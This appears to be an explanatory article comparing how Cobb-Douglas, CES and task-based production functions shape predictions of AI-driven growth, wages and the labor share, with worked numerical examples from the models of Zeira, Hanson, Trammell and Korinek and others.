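# How predictions of AI-driven growth depend on the production function: Cobb-Douglas, CES and task-based models

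## Production functions and the three results being compared

A production function is a formula that gives the output of a firm or a whole economy from the quantities of inputs it uses. Economists who study artificial intelligence and growth usually start with two inputs, labor (L) and capital (K). Capital covers machines, buildings, software and other equipment. Output (Y) is everything the economy makes in a year. The production function is then Y = F(K, L), and economists disagree about which formula to use for F.

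Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, survey models in which AI lowers the growth rate, raises it to a new steady rate, or makes output infinite in finite time. These results differ partly because of different assumptions about how much work AI will take over and how fast. But two economists who agree on those assumptions can still reach opposite conclusions if one uses a production function in which machines can make up for a shortage of workers and the other uses one in which they cannot.

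### Output, pay and income shares

Most of these models assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. Trammell and Korinek justify this by arguing that a doubled earth, with twice the labor and twice the capital, would presumably produce twice as much. But if machines accumulate while the workforce stays the same size, each additional machine usually adds less output than the one before it, because there are fewer workers per machine. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

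An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. In a competitive market, the input's price equals its marginal product, because if a firm paid workers less, a rival could profit by offering them more. Under constant returns to scale, these payments add up to total output, so the production function determines both total income and who receives it. The labor share is the wage times the number of workers, divided by output. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, describes it as the part of the economy's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest goes to profits, dividends, rents and interest.

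With the formula Y = K^(1/3)·L^(2/3), 1,000 workers and 1,000 machines produce 1,000 units of output. The wage is 2/3 of a unit, and the labor share is two-thirds. If the number of machines rises to 8,000, output only doubles, to 2,000. The marginal product of a machine falls from 1/3 to 1/12, while the wage doubles to 4/3. The earnings of a machine therefore fall from half the wage to a sixteenth of it. In this particular formula, that eightfold relative fall exactly offsets the eightfold rise in the number of machines, so workers still receive two-thirds of output.

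### The elasticity of substitution

Whether that cancellation happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because nobody buys more left shoes per right shoe when left shoes become cheaper. Perfect substitutes are the other extreme, because buyers take only the cheaper of the two.

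The effect on incomes depends on whether the elasticity is above or below one. If the relative supply of a good rises by 1% and the elasticity is 0.5, its relative price has to fall by 2% before buyers will take the extra supply, so its sellers earn a smaller share of total spending. With an elasticity of 2, the price has to fall by only 0.5%, and their share grows. Trammell and Korinek's example of the first case is food, which took a much larger part of people's incomes when it was scarce. Their example of the second is factory goods, which substitute easily for handmade ones and took a growing part of spending as they became plentiful.

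Economists call inputs gross complements when their elasticity of substitution is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. Here, ε is the elasticity between capital and labor, and σ is the elasticity between tasks.

### Cobb-Douglas, CES and task-based forms

| Form | Formula | Elasticity | What sets the income shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α) | ε is exactly one | The exponents: α for capital, 1−α for labor |
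| CES (constant elasticity of substitution) | Y = [(A_K·K)^ρ + (A_L·L)^ρ]^(1/ρ) | ε can take any constant value, with ρ = (ε−1)/ε | The ratio of effective capital to effective labor, and ε |
| Task-based | Y = A·(average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where capital or labor supplies the amount X of each task | σ, with ρ = (σ−1)/σ | The automated share of tasks b, the ratio of capital to labor, and σ |

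A is the general level of technology. Capital-augmenting technology, A_K, acts like extra capital, and labor-augmenting technology, A_L, acts like extra labor. The substitution parameter ρ is negative when the elasticity is below one, zero when it is one (the Cobb-Douglas case) and positive when it is above one. The CES family runs from fixed proportions (the shoes) to perfect substitution, where output is a plain sum of effective capital and effective labor.

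The task-based form specifies whether capital or labor does each task, rather than setting a third value for the elasticity. Output requires many tasks, of which capital does a fraction b and labor does the rest. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car assembly line. For each task, such as welding the chassis, the firm uses whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine. But more welding does not make up for missing brakes. Capital and labor may therefore be perfect substitutes within a task, while the elasticity across tasks may be close to zero.

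The model therefore still needs a rule for combining the tasks, either Cobb-Douglas, as in Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, or CES. If b stays fixed, the result is a Cobb-Douglas or CES function of total capital and total labor, with an elasticity equal to σ. The task-based form adds b, which distinguishes acquiring more or better machines from using machines for new kinds of work. The older formulas have no obvious term for this distinction.

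The same choice also comes up in models that explain technological progress instead of taking it as given. These models contain an idea production function, a formula that gives the rate of progress from research inputs and existing knowledge. Research, too, consists of tasks that people or machines might do.

### The two regularities a model has to fit

Any of these formulas can produce dramatic predictions, so economists usually check whether the same formula, applied to the past, roughly reproduces the economic record of the twentieth century. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the economist Nicholas Kaldor set out a short list of long-run regularities for this purpose. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, state that output per worker and capital per worker grow at rates without a trend, and that the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output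 and capital's share of income also show no trend. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of their survey, reduce the list to two: roughly constant growth in output per person and a roughly constant labor share.

The first regularity has held up well in the United States, where growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, according to the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, though *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* documents a slowdown in output per worker in both the United States and the United Kingdom since the 1970s. The second regularity, a constant labor share, seems to describe the postwar decades well but not the years since 2000. The US labor share held between about 60% and 65% from World War Two until early this century, then fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).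 A Cobb-Douglas function with a fixed exponent cannot produce such a fall, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give as one reason economists moved to CES.

The two regularities together restrict the forms technological progress can take. If ε is below one and the economy only accumulates machines, labor becomes the scarce input, output per worker approaches a ceiling, and capital's share of income falls towards zero, so both regularities fail. Better machines do not prevent this, because capital-augmenting technology has the same effect as more machines.

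Labor-augmenting technology can produce steady growth with constant income shares. If every worker becomes 2% more effective each year, effective labor grows by 2% a year. As long as people save a large enough constant fraction of output, capital also grows at 2%, and constant returns then make output grow at 2%. The income shares stay constant because the ratio of effective capital to effective labor does not change.

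Jones and Scrimgeour (2004), in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*, restate a result that Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961. If output per worker grows at a constant positive rate while capital and labor keep constant, nonzero shares of income, then it must be possible to write technological progress along that path as purely labor-augmenting. They explain that a constant capital share and a constant ratio of capital to output imply a constant marginal product of capital. Since capital per worker keeps rising, labor-augmenting progress has to offset the growing scarcity of labor at exactly the rate output per worker grows.

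Cobb-Douglas satisfies the theorem automatically because the two kinds of technology are interchangeable in it. With α at one-third, making machines twice as effective raises output as much as making workers about 41% more effective. Below an elasticity of one, that equivalence disappears and the theorem becomes a real restriction. The theorem does not explain why inventors would produce labor-augmenting technology. Trammell and Korinek suggest that they do so because, when labor is the scarcer input, inventions that relieve the scarcity are the most profitable.

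The theorem also implies that if AI is simply a better kind of capital, it cannot sustain growth on its own as long as ε stays below one. The models that predict a transformation therefore change something else as well, usually ε or the automated share b.

### Four ways for growth to rise

"AI will raise growth" can mean at least four things. The table shows output over fifty years, starting from 100 in an economy that grows at 2% a year.

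| Path | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 122 | 149 | 182 | 223 | 272 |
| One-off rise of 10% in the first decade | 134 | 164 | 200 | 245 | 299 |
| Growth rate of 4% from the start | 149 | 223 | 332 | 495 | 739 |
| Double-exponential: the growth rate starts at 2% and doubles every ten years | 133 | 238 | 754 | 7,580 | about 767,000 |
| Hyperbolic: the growth rate starts at 2% and rises in proportion to output | 125 | 167 | 250 | 500 | infinite |

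After a one-off rise in output, growth returns to 2% and output remains permanently 10% above its old path. If the growth rate instead rises once and then stays constant, output moves further above its old path every year.

The last two rows show explosive growth, meaning that growth rates rise without limit. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call an explosion Type I if output remains finite at every date and Type II if output becomes infinite in finite time. Double-exponential growth is Type I and hyperbolic growth is Type II. Trammell and Korinek explain how output can become infinite in finite time by counting doublings. On the hyperbolic path in the table, output first doubles after 25 years. By then the growth rate has doubled too, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years, the one after that 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

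Hyperbolic growth is mathematically more extreme than double-exponential growth, but it may be slower over any horizon that matters. In the table, the hyperbolic path trails the double-exponential path until less than three days before the end of year 50. Some authors avoid the distinction and call growth explosive once it passes a threshold such as 30% a year. By that standard, the double-exponential path becomes explosive around year 39 and the hyperbolic path around year 47. Nobody expects infinite output, and Trammell and Korinek treat these curves as describing growth only until land, energy or some other limit takes over.

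### Acceleration, bottlenecks and the labor share

Models of AI and growth disagree mainly about three results. One is acceleration: whether automation produces any of the paths above, and which.

Another question is whether the tasks that resist automation hold everything else back. Economists call a task a weak link or bottleneck if it limits total output however abundant the other tasks become. Bottlenecks arise when σ is below one. In the related Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, activities that improve slowly tend to take a growing share of spending and so determine the rate of overall growth. Aghion and colleagues describe growth as constrained by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the example of a desktop computer, which today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s but does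 not make its user 100 million times more productive.

The third result is the change in the labor share, the fraction of total income that goes to workers. This fraction can fall while wages rise, if total income grows enough.

A result does not depend on the production function if it still holds when one function replaces another while saving, technological progress, the automated share b, and the starting levels of output and the labor share stay the same. As an example, suppose capital does half the tasks in an economy and labor starts with half the income. Capital then increases 100-fold, while the workforce and b stay fixed.

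| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output rises by a factor of | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Ceiling on output as capital grows further | Twice the starting level | None | None |
| Labor share moves from 50% to | 99% | 50% | 9% |
| Wage rises by a factor of | 3.9 | 10 | 5.5 |

Output and wages rise in every column, but by different amounts. A bottleneck in the strict sense, a ceiling on output, exists only at σ = 0.5. Whether the labor share rises, stays constant or falls depends only on the elasticity. Wages rise most in the Cobb-Douglas column, because output grows little at σ = 0.5 and the owners of machines receive most of the extra output at σ = 2.

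The example cannot show whether growth accelerates, because capital rises only once. Whether it does depends on what happens when the economy saves part of its extra output and uses it to build more machines. The example also cannot distinguish the task-based form from an ordinary CES function with the same elasticity and starting shares, which would give identical numbers in every cell, because their results differ only when b changes.

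## Cobb-Douglas models of automation, 1956 to 2001

### Why saving alone cannot sustain growth

In 1956 the economist Robert Solow developed what became the standard model of how an economy grows by saving and building machines. In his model, people save a constant fraction of output and turn it into machines, while a constant fraction of existing machines wears out each year.

Suppose that in the economy with 1,000 workers and the formula Y = K^(1/3)·L^(2/3), people save 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year. With 1,000 machines, the economy produces 1,000 units, adds 200 machines and loses 50, so its capital stock grows by 15%. With 8,000 machines, it produces 2,000 units, adds 400 machines and loses 400, so growth stops. If people then save 40%, growth resumes until the economy has about 22,600 machines and produces about 2,830 units.

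Output has no ceiling under Cobb-Douglas, but growth still stops because, with α at one-third, each doubling of output requires eight times as many machines, while savings only double. Trammell and Korinek note that capital accumulation alone therefore cannot sustain growth in output per person when the elasticity of substitution is one, just as it cannot when the elasticity is below one. Returns diminish more slowly when α is higher. Doubling output requires 2.8 times as many machines at α = 2/3 and 2.2 times as many at α = 0.9. At α = 1 it requires exactly twice as many, so saving could sustain growth forever.

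As long as α is below one, lasting growth in output per person must come from technology. If the general level of technology, A, grows at a rate g, output per person grows at g plus α times the growth of capital per person. With a constant saving rate, capital eventually grows as fast as output, so growth per person equals g + α × (growth per person), or g/(1−α). At α = 1/3, a 1% improvement in technology first raises output by 1%. The extra saving eventually raises capital by 1% too, which adds another third of a per cent to output, then a ninth, and so on, for a total of 1.5%.

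### Zeira's model: automation raises α

Solow's model treats α as a constant. In Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, α depends on how many tasks machines do. Aghion and colleagues present a simple version in which output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of n tasks:

Y = A·X₁^(α₁)·X₂^(α₂)·…·Xₙ^(αₙ), where the exponents add up to one.

One unit of labor produces one unit of any task that still needs people, and one unit of capital produces one unit of any automated task. The exponents again set the income shares, so capital's share is the sum of the exponents of the automated tasks. Firms spread capital over those tasks, and labor over the rest, in proportion to the exponents. Collecting terms gives

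Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α),

up to a constant factor, with α equal to that sum. If all tasks are equally important, α is simply the automated share b.

Automating one more task therefore changes the exponent α, whereas in Solow's model better technology changes only A. Putting the new exponent into g/(1−α), with g = 1%, gives the following long-run results.

| Automated share b | Growth per person | Labor share | Years for output per person to double |
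|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% | 70 |
| 1/3 | 1.5% | 67% | 47 |
| 2/3 | 3% | 33% | 23 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 7 |

Each automated task moves that task's share of spending from workers to the owners of machines. This raises the growth rate, which equals g divided by the labor share. Most of the acceleration comes late. Automating the first third of tasks adds half a percentage point to growth, while raising the automated share from two-thirds to nine-tenths adds seven points.

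An economy settles at these rates if b then stays fixed. If b keeps rising towards one while technology improves, the growth rate rises without limit. Trammell and Korinek note that if technology does not improve, a one-time increase in b leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. Automation therefore speeds up growth in this model only by multiplying the effect of technological progress from other sources.

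Wages eventually grow at the faster rate too, but labor receives a smaller share of income. When b rises from one-third to two-thirds, the labor share halves. If we ignore any immediate jump in output and assume the faster growth starts at once, wages would take about 47 years to return to their old path.

In Cobb-Douglas models, the tasks left to people slow growth, which would rise without limit if machines did those tasks too. These tasks never put a ceiling on output, though they can in later task-based models with an elasticity of substitution below one.

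### The twentieth-century record

Machines have been taking over human work since the Industrial Revolution, so Zeira's model implies that growth and capital's share of income should have been rising for two centuries. Aghion and colleagues count this implication against the model because it contradicts both of Kaldor's regularities. In the model, with g at 1%, even a rise in the automated share from one-third to one-half increases growth from 1.5% to 2% and lowers the labor share from 67% to 50%.

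The US labor share has fallen since 2000, as the model predicts. If growth equals g divided by the labor share, the fall from 65% to 52.8% should also have raised growth by almost a quarter, but output per worker has grown more slowly since the 1970s than before. A slowdown in g could have offset the effect, so the recent figures do not refute the model. The postwar decades are harder to explain, because machines took over much farm and factory work while the labor share hardly moved.

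Automation is compatible with stable income shares if people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, so that b stays constant. *Machines as Engines of Growth* (Zeira 2006) offers another explanation by adding a service good that machines never take over. Labor's share of income then falls within industry but not in the economy as a whole. Both changes make the simple model fit the record by removing its prediction that automation lowers the overall labor share.

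### Rising wages as the trigger for automation

In Zeira's model, the automated share rises with wages because firms automate a job when that is cheaper than employing workers. Suppose a job takes two workers and 10 units of capital in tools, and a machine that replaces them takes 50 units of capital. The machine needs 40 more units of capital but saves two wages, so it pays once a year's wage exceeds the yearly cost of 20 units of capital. Firms therefore automate the jobs with the cheapest machines first, and don't automate jobs such as engineer or chief executive, where a machine would be extremely expensive, until wages are much higher.

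Automation raises wages in this model. When machines produce more of one good, workers who make complementary goods become more valuable, and their higher wages make the next machine worth building. This feedback can sustain growth even if general productivity never improves, but only if productivity is high enough relative to the average cost of the machines. Below that threshold, wages stop rising, firms stop automating and growth ends. If productivity is very low, even the first machine is unprofitable. Monopoly power hinders growth because it lowers wages, which reduces the incentive to automate.

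### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

The economist Robin Hanson applied the same comparison of costs to machines that can do any human job. He announced a first version of his model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) and developed it in 2001 in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. With his preferred numbers, the production function is

Y = A·L^0.25·K^0.5·M^0.02,

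where M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. L is the number of human workers plus the number of machine workers, so the two are perfect substitutes.

An investor who buys a computer has to earn back the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper. At first this cost is far above the wage, so nobody builds machine workers. Labor earns a constant share of output in this period, so wages rise in line with output per person while computer prices fall. Once the cost of a computer equals the wage, investors build as many machine workers as the economy can use, and the growth rate jumps.

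The size of the jump follows from a version of g/(1−α). Hanson assumes that the population grows by 1.5% a year, that general technology improves by 1% and that computer prices halve every two years, a rate of about 35% a year. Before the switch, growth is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3%.

After it, labor's exponent of 0.25 moves to computers, and growth is

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45%.

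World output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The denominator in Hanson's formula halves, which doubles growth, much as automation does in Zeira's model. The numerator rises fivefold because rapid improvement in computers now applies to 27% of inputs instead of 2%. Hanson's result therefore depends heavily on how fast he assumes computer prices fall.

| Computer prices | Growth before the switch | Growth after the switch |
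|---|---|---|
| Halve every two years (Hanson's assumption) | 4.3% | 45% |
| Halve every four years | 3.6% | 25% |
| Stay constant | 2.9% | 4.3% |

The evidence for the first row was the long record of falling hardware prices, and the growth rate before the switch was similar to those in world statistics. Hanson argued that readers should not dismiss a 45% growth rate as absurd, because a projection from earlier accelerations in world growth gave a median date of about 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every one or two years. He called that projection very uncertain, and the date has passed without such a change.

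After the switch, a worker can earn no more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, so wages fall as fast as computer prices, possibly below what a person needs to live. People's incomes can still rise quickly if they own a constant fraction of the capital. If customers insist on being served by people in some jobs, and those jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise with output again. Under Cobb-Douglas, a small set of jobs reserved for people therefore slows growth only moderately and preserves a small but constant labor share.

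In the basic model, machines become able to compete for every job on the same day. Hanson also worked out a gradual version, in which jobs lie along a continuous range, ordered by how large an advantage people have over computers. Computers do all jobs below a certain point in the range, and that point moves up as computers get cheaper. Even so, computers could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years if people's advantage in the job three-quarters of the way up the range is three times their advantage in the job a quarter of the way up. This assumes that computer prices halve every two years and that output per person grows by 22% a year during the transition.

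These versions treat technological progress as given. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience, and its results were far more sensitive to human labor's exponent. Lowering the exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerated continually.

### A switch without better robots

Cheaper computers drive much of Hanson's result, but the switch itself does not require them. Trammell and Korinek show this in a later model inspired by his, in which capital can serve either as equipment for workers or as robots that replace them:

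Y = A·(equipment)^α·(workers + θ × capital used as robots)^(1−α).

Here θ is the number of workers that one unit of capital can replace. Before any robots are built, one more unit of capital adds α·Y/K to output if it is used as equipment and θ·(1−α)·Y/L if it is used as a robot. Robots therefore become worth building once capital per worker, K/L, exceeds (1/θ)·α/(1−α).

With α at one-third, the threshold is half the capital needed to replace one worker. If a robot that does one person's work takes as much capital as 100 ordinary machines, robots become worth building once there are 50 machines per worker. An economy that starts with 8 machines per worker and increases that number by 1.5% a year reaches 50 after about 123 years, even if robots never improve. Halving the capital needed for a robot brings the date forward by 47 years.

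Past the threshold, total capital and human labor become perfect substitutes at the margin, although the production function is still Cobb-Douglas. This happens because investors split extra capital between equipment and robots to keep the two in balance. Output becomes proportional to A times a weighted sum of total capital and human labor. If A grows at a constant rate, growth becomes double-exponential and the labor share falls to zero. Wages depend on how fast A grows relative to robot productivity. With α at one-third and A growing at 1% a year, wages rise if robot productivity grows by less than 3% a year and fall if it grows faster.

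Trammell and Korinek trace the idea that high wages encourage automation back at least to the historian H. J. Habakkuk in 1962. They conclude that if machines could do all work at some finite cost, however high, a period of rapid growth and a falling labor share will probably come eventually, whether or not current data show signs of it. Their argument holds only if wages keep rising until then and machines can do every job. Evidence that high wages have encouraged firms to automate particular jobs supports the mechanism, but it cannot show that every job has a machine substitute at some finite price.

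### Land and natural resources

Growth keeps accelerating in this last model, while Hanson's economy settles at a steady 45%. The difference arises because Hanson's exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling all the listed inputs less than doubles output. A natural reason for such diminishing returns is an input that nobody can produce more of, such as land. Trammell and Korinek add one explicitly:

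Y = A·F(K, L)^0.95·W^0.05.

W is the fixed supply of land and other natural resources, which earns 5% of income, and F combines capital and labor. After full automation, machines provide nearly all of F, and the economy behaves like Solow's, but with land in place of labor and a capital exponent of 0.95. Growth is then steady at g/(1−0.95), or 20% a year if g is 1%. The same progress produces growth of only 1.5% when capital's exponent is one-third. The labor share still falls to zero, with 95% of income going to the owners of machines and 5% to landowners.

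Land, the fixed factor, also removes one way wages could rise. General technological progress raises wages in a model without land, even when robots are perfect substitutes for people. Once land is included, investors respond to progress by building machines until the return on them falls back to the level savers require, so a worker who does the same job as a machine gets no lasting raise.

This growth rate is inversely proportional to land's share, so a 10% share would give 10% growth and a 2% share would give 50%. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of income and that this share has not risen appreciably. They add that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the earth's surface, and that the "rare-earth" metals in electronics are widespread, though at low concentrations. This is good evidence that resources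 do not limit output now, but weaker evidence that they would not limit it during a long boom. If energy use grew in step with output, growth of 20% a year would multiply it 5,000-fold in 47 years.

The Cobb-Douglas form assumes a specific degree to which other inputs can substitute for scarce land, and the long-run outcome changes completely if substitution is easier or harder than that. The table assumes full automation and steady progress in general technology, except in the first row, where technology stands still.

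| Elasticity between land and other inputs | Output | Land's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | Approaches a ceiling | Rises to 100% |
| Exactly one (Cobb-Douglas) | Grows steadily, at g/0.05 for a 5% share | Stays at 5% |
| Above one | Growth keeps accelerating, as if land did not matter | Falls to zero |

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz studied the case in the first row in 2019. In Trammell and Korinek's account of their model, land is plentiful at first and earns little. As machines accumulate, land becomes the scarce input, its owners end up with nearly all income, and wages fall towards zero. Growth can continue only if technology raises the output from each unit of land, and in the long run output grows no faster than that technology improves.

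The ceiling may be far above today's output. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a starting land share of 5%, it is twenty times the starting level. Land's share would rise in proportion to output, reaching 50% when output had grown tenfold. So far the share has not risen appreciably, which fits the Cobb-Douglas row. But it would also fit an elasticity below one if resource-saving technology had kept pace with growth, and in the scarce-land model the share is low before the limit starts to bind. Trammell and Korinek choose Cobb-Douglas as a middle case, since an elasticity above one would mean that resources never slow growth.

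### Rapid growth with a constant labor share

In all these models, growth that comes from replacing workers reduces labor's share of income. There is one exception, which depends on using different production functions for different goods. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines without human help, while consumer goods still need people:

consumption = (capital used for consumer goods)^α·L^(1−α).

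Because capital reproduces itself without labor, its growth is not subject to diminishing returns. If capital grows by 20% a year and α is one-third, consumption grows at a third of that rate, or 6.7%. Workers in the consumer industries keep two-thirds of those industries' income, and their wages also grow by 6.7% a year. If the machines get better at building machines, growth accelerates while labor's share stays the same.

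Trammell and Korinek set this case aside as an edge case because it requires an elasticity of exactly one in consumer goods. If the elasticity is above one, the labor share falls to zero as capital accumulates, and if it is below one, consumption can keep growing only as fast as labor-augmenting technology improves. But they see some resemblance to recent decades, in which manufacturing has used more and more capital while demand for labor in consumer services has stayed high.

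Labor's share stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, but it could remain large through several decades of very fast growth if the elasticity were close to one. Suppose labor starts with two-thirds of the consumer industries' income and their capital grows 20% a year, which increases it 1,000-fold in 38 years. Labor's share would fall to 52% with an elasticity of 1.1 and rise to 81% with an elasticity of 0.9.

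The exception also assumes that robots cannot take over workers' jobs in the consumer industries. *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) drops this assumption in a more general model. Its central condition is self-replication, which means that machines and robots can produce more robots at a finite cost without people. In one example, a robot does the work of ν people, and the industry that makes robots has an elasticity of 0.5 between machines and labor. When machines are abundant, one robot in that industry can produce 2ν robots. If ν is one-half or less, robots cannot replace themselves, growth ends and labor keeps 50% of income. If ν is above one-half and some households save patiently enough, growth continues indefinitely and labor's share falls to zero. A Cobb-Douglas robot industry always satisfies the self-replication condition.

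Some goods may by their nature require human labor, and Ray and Mookherjee mention live music and handmade pottery. If only consumer goods are protected from automation in this way, labor's long-run share of income can be no larger than the share of spending that goes to the protected goods. These goods become ever more expensive relative to everything else. The labor share still falls to zero if buyers respond by moving most of their spending to cheaper automated goods, but it need not if they keep spending a constant fraction on the protected goods.

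## The CES form and the threshold at an elasticity of one

In 1961 Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the CES function, which allows ε, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, to differ from one. Growth, bottlenecks and the labor share behave differently depending on whether ε is above or below one, and Cobb-Douglas is the case where ε equals one.

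### What happens as machines accumulate

Suppose capital per worker, k, and output per worker, y, both start at one, and capital starts with a share α of income. The CES function is then

y = [α·k^ρ + (1−α)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε−1)/ε.

If ε is below one, ρ is negative. As k grows without limit, k^ρ shrinks to zero and output per worker approaches a ceiling of (1−α)^(1/ρ). If ε is one, the function becomes y = k^α, which has no ceiling. If ε is above one, ρ is positive, so k^ρ and output per worker both grow without limit as k does.

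The absence of a ceiling does not guarantee lasting growth, because machines wear out and people must replace them out of savings. What matters is output per machine:

y/k = [α + (1−α)·k^(−ρ)]^(1/ρ).

When ε is one or less, output per machine falls towards zero as machines accumulate, and eventually savings only cover replacements. When ε is above one, output per machine never falls below α^(1/ρ). With a constant workforce, accumulation alone can then sustain growth if the saving rate times this minimum exceeds the rate at which machines wear out. Solow's 1956 paper includes an example with an elasticity of two, in which capital per worker grows forever without technological progress if people save enough.

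This condition is hard to meet. The earlier Cobb-Douglas economy of 1,000 workers, with 20% saving and 5% wear, stopped growing at 8,000 machines and 2,000 units of output. From the same starting point, growth stops at 5,500 machines and 1,375 units if ε is 0.5, and at 16,000 machines and 4,000 units if ε is 2. Growth continues forever only if ε is above about 4.8, and even under perfect substitution it settles at 1.7% a year. For growth to continue forever with ε at 2, people would have to save more than 45% of output, or machines would have to be more than 2.25 times as productive.

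An elasticity above one is therefore necessary but not sufficient for growth through accumulation alone. Capital-augmenting technology raises the minimum output per machine in proportion, so if machines improve steadily, an economy with any elasticity above one eventually meets the remaining condition.

The next table shows what happens if capital increases 100-fold while the workforce and technology stay the same. Capital starts with a third of income.

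| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.25 | ε = 2 | Perfect substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output rises by a factor of | 1.49 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 16 | 34 |
| Labor share moves from 67% to | 99.5% | 67% | 44% | 17% | 2% |
| Wage rises by a factor of | 2.2 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4 | 1 (no change) |
| Minimum output per machine, relative to the start | 0 | 0 | 0.4% | 11% | 33% |

At ε = 0.5 the ceiling is 1.5 times the starting output, so the hundredfold increase in capital achieves nearly all the possible gain. The machines' owners would together earn 98% less than before, so investors would stop building machines long before capital reached that level. At ε = 2, the owners would together earn 40 times as much as before.

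### Machines that build machines

Perfect substitution gives the simplest growth model:

Y = A_K·K + A_L·L.

Trammell and Korinek interpret A_K as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A_K is constant and high enough, output eventually grows at a steady rate, because each generation of machines builds the next. If A_K grows at a constant rate, growth becomes double-exponential.

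Crossing the threshold also changes which inventions are profitable. Once machines can replace workers, labor is no longer the scarce input, and Trammell and Korinek conclude that inventors will typically switch from making workers more effective to making better machines. Better machines raise A_K, which turns steady growth into accelerating growth.

People might respond to higher incomes by saving less, which would slow capital accumulation. If automation lowers the labor share, however, saving might rise, because people who live on wages currently save a smaller fraction of their income than people who live on capital. In some models, retirees hold most of the capital and spend it, so a falling labor share reduces saving instead.

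Trammell and Korinek argue that lower saving could not stop the acceleration under standard assumptions about households. In the standard model, consumption grows each year by (r − δ)/η, where r is the interest rate, δ measures impatience and η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. With r at 21%, δ at 1% and η at 2, consumption grows by 10% a year. Better machines keep raising r, so consumption growth keeps rising too. To prevent this, η would have to rise fast enough and without limit as people became richer.

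### When wages rise and when they fall

In the two-input CES function, if labor-augmenting technology does not change, the wage is proportional to

y^(1/ε).

When ε is 2, a 16-fold increase in output per worker therefore raises the wage fourfold. With a higher elasticity, output can grow more, but workers receive a smaller share of the growth. In the table, wages rise most when ε is about 1.25, even though the labor share falls from 67% to 44%.

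With constant returns to scale and only capital and labor as inputs, more capital cannot lower the average wage. The owner of a new machine receives the output it adds. If returns to capital diminish, the owners of existing machines earn less, and the income they lose goes to workers. Under perfect substitution, returns to capital do not diminish, so workers gain nothing.

Better technology, unlike more capital, can lower wages. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which people can use capital either as robots that work alone or as equipment for workers:

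Y = A·(capital used as robots) + (capital used as equipment)^α·(A_L·L)^(1−α).

Suppose each worker has 8 machines, α is one-third and labor-augmenting technology, A_L, is one. Another machine used as equipment adds 1/12 of a unit of output, so investors use capital as robots only if a robot produces at least that much. If robots improve until each produces 1/6 of a unit, investors convert equipment into robots until each worker has only 2.8 machines left. Output per person rises by 14%, but the wage falls by 29%, from 1.33 to 0.94 units, because capital has moved away from workers. That shift cannot happen in a model with only one use for capital. Wages then rise over time only if A_L grows more than half as fast as robot productivity.

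A third input can produce a similar result. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models an economy of workers and retirees in which firms use labor, AI capital and other physical capital. Labor and AI capital combine through a CES function with an elasticity of 2, and the other capital enters in Cobb-Douglas form with an exponent of 0.33. If hours worked and the other capital stay fixed, 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%, and lowers the labor share by 1.03%.

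In Yango's model, more AI lowers the labor share whenever the elasticity between labor and AI is above one, but it lowers the wage only when the elasticity is above 1/0.33, or about 3. Wages can fall even when AI is an imperfect substitute for labor, because AI and workers share a fixed amount of physical capital. If physical capital grew in proportion to the combined input of labor and AI, wages would rise at any finite elasticity, as in the two-input model. Yango considers an elasticity above 3 implausible on empirical grounds, but the estimates supporting this view mostly concern ordinary capital, and direct estimates for AI are scarce.

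### Nordhaus's model of an economic singularity

In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person could do. He still expected no great acceleration in productivity and thought that almost all the gains would go to workers. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, traces these conclusions to Simon's assumptions that interest rates and the capital share would stay nearly constant. Nordhaus replaced the constant share with an elasticity of substitution that could differ from one.

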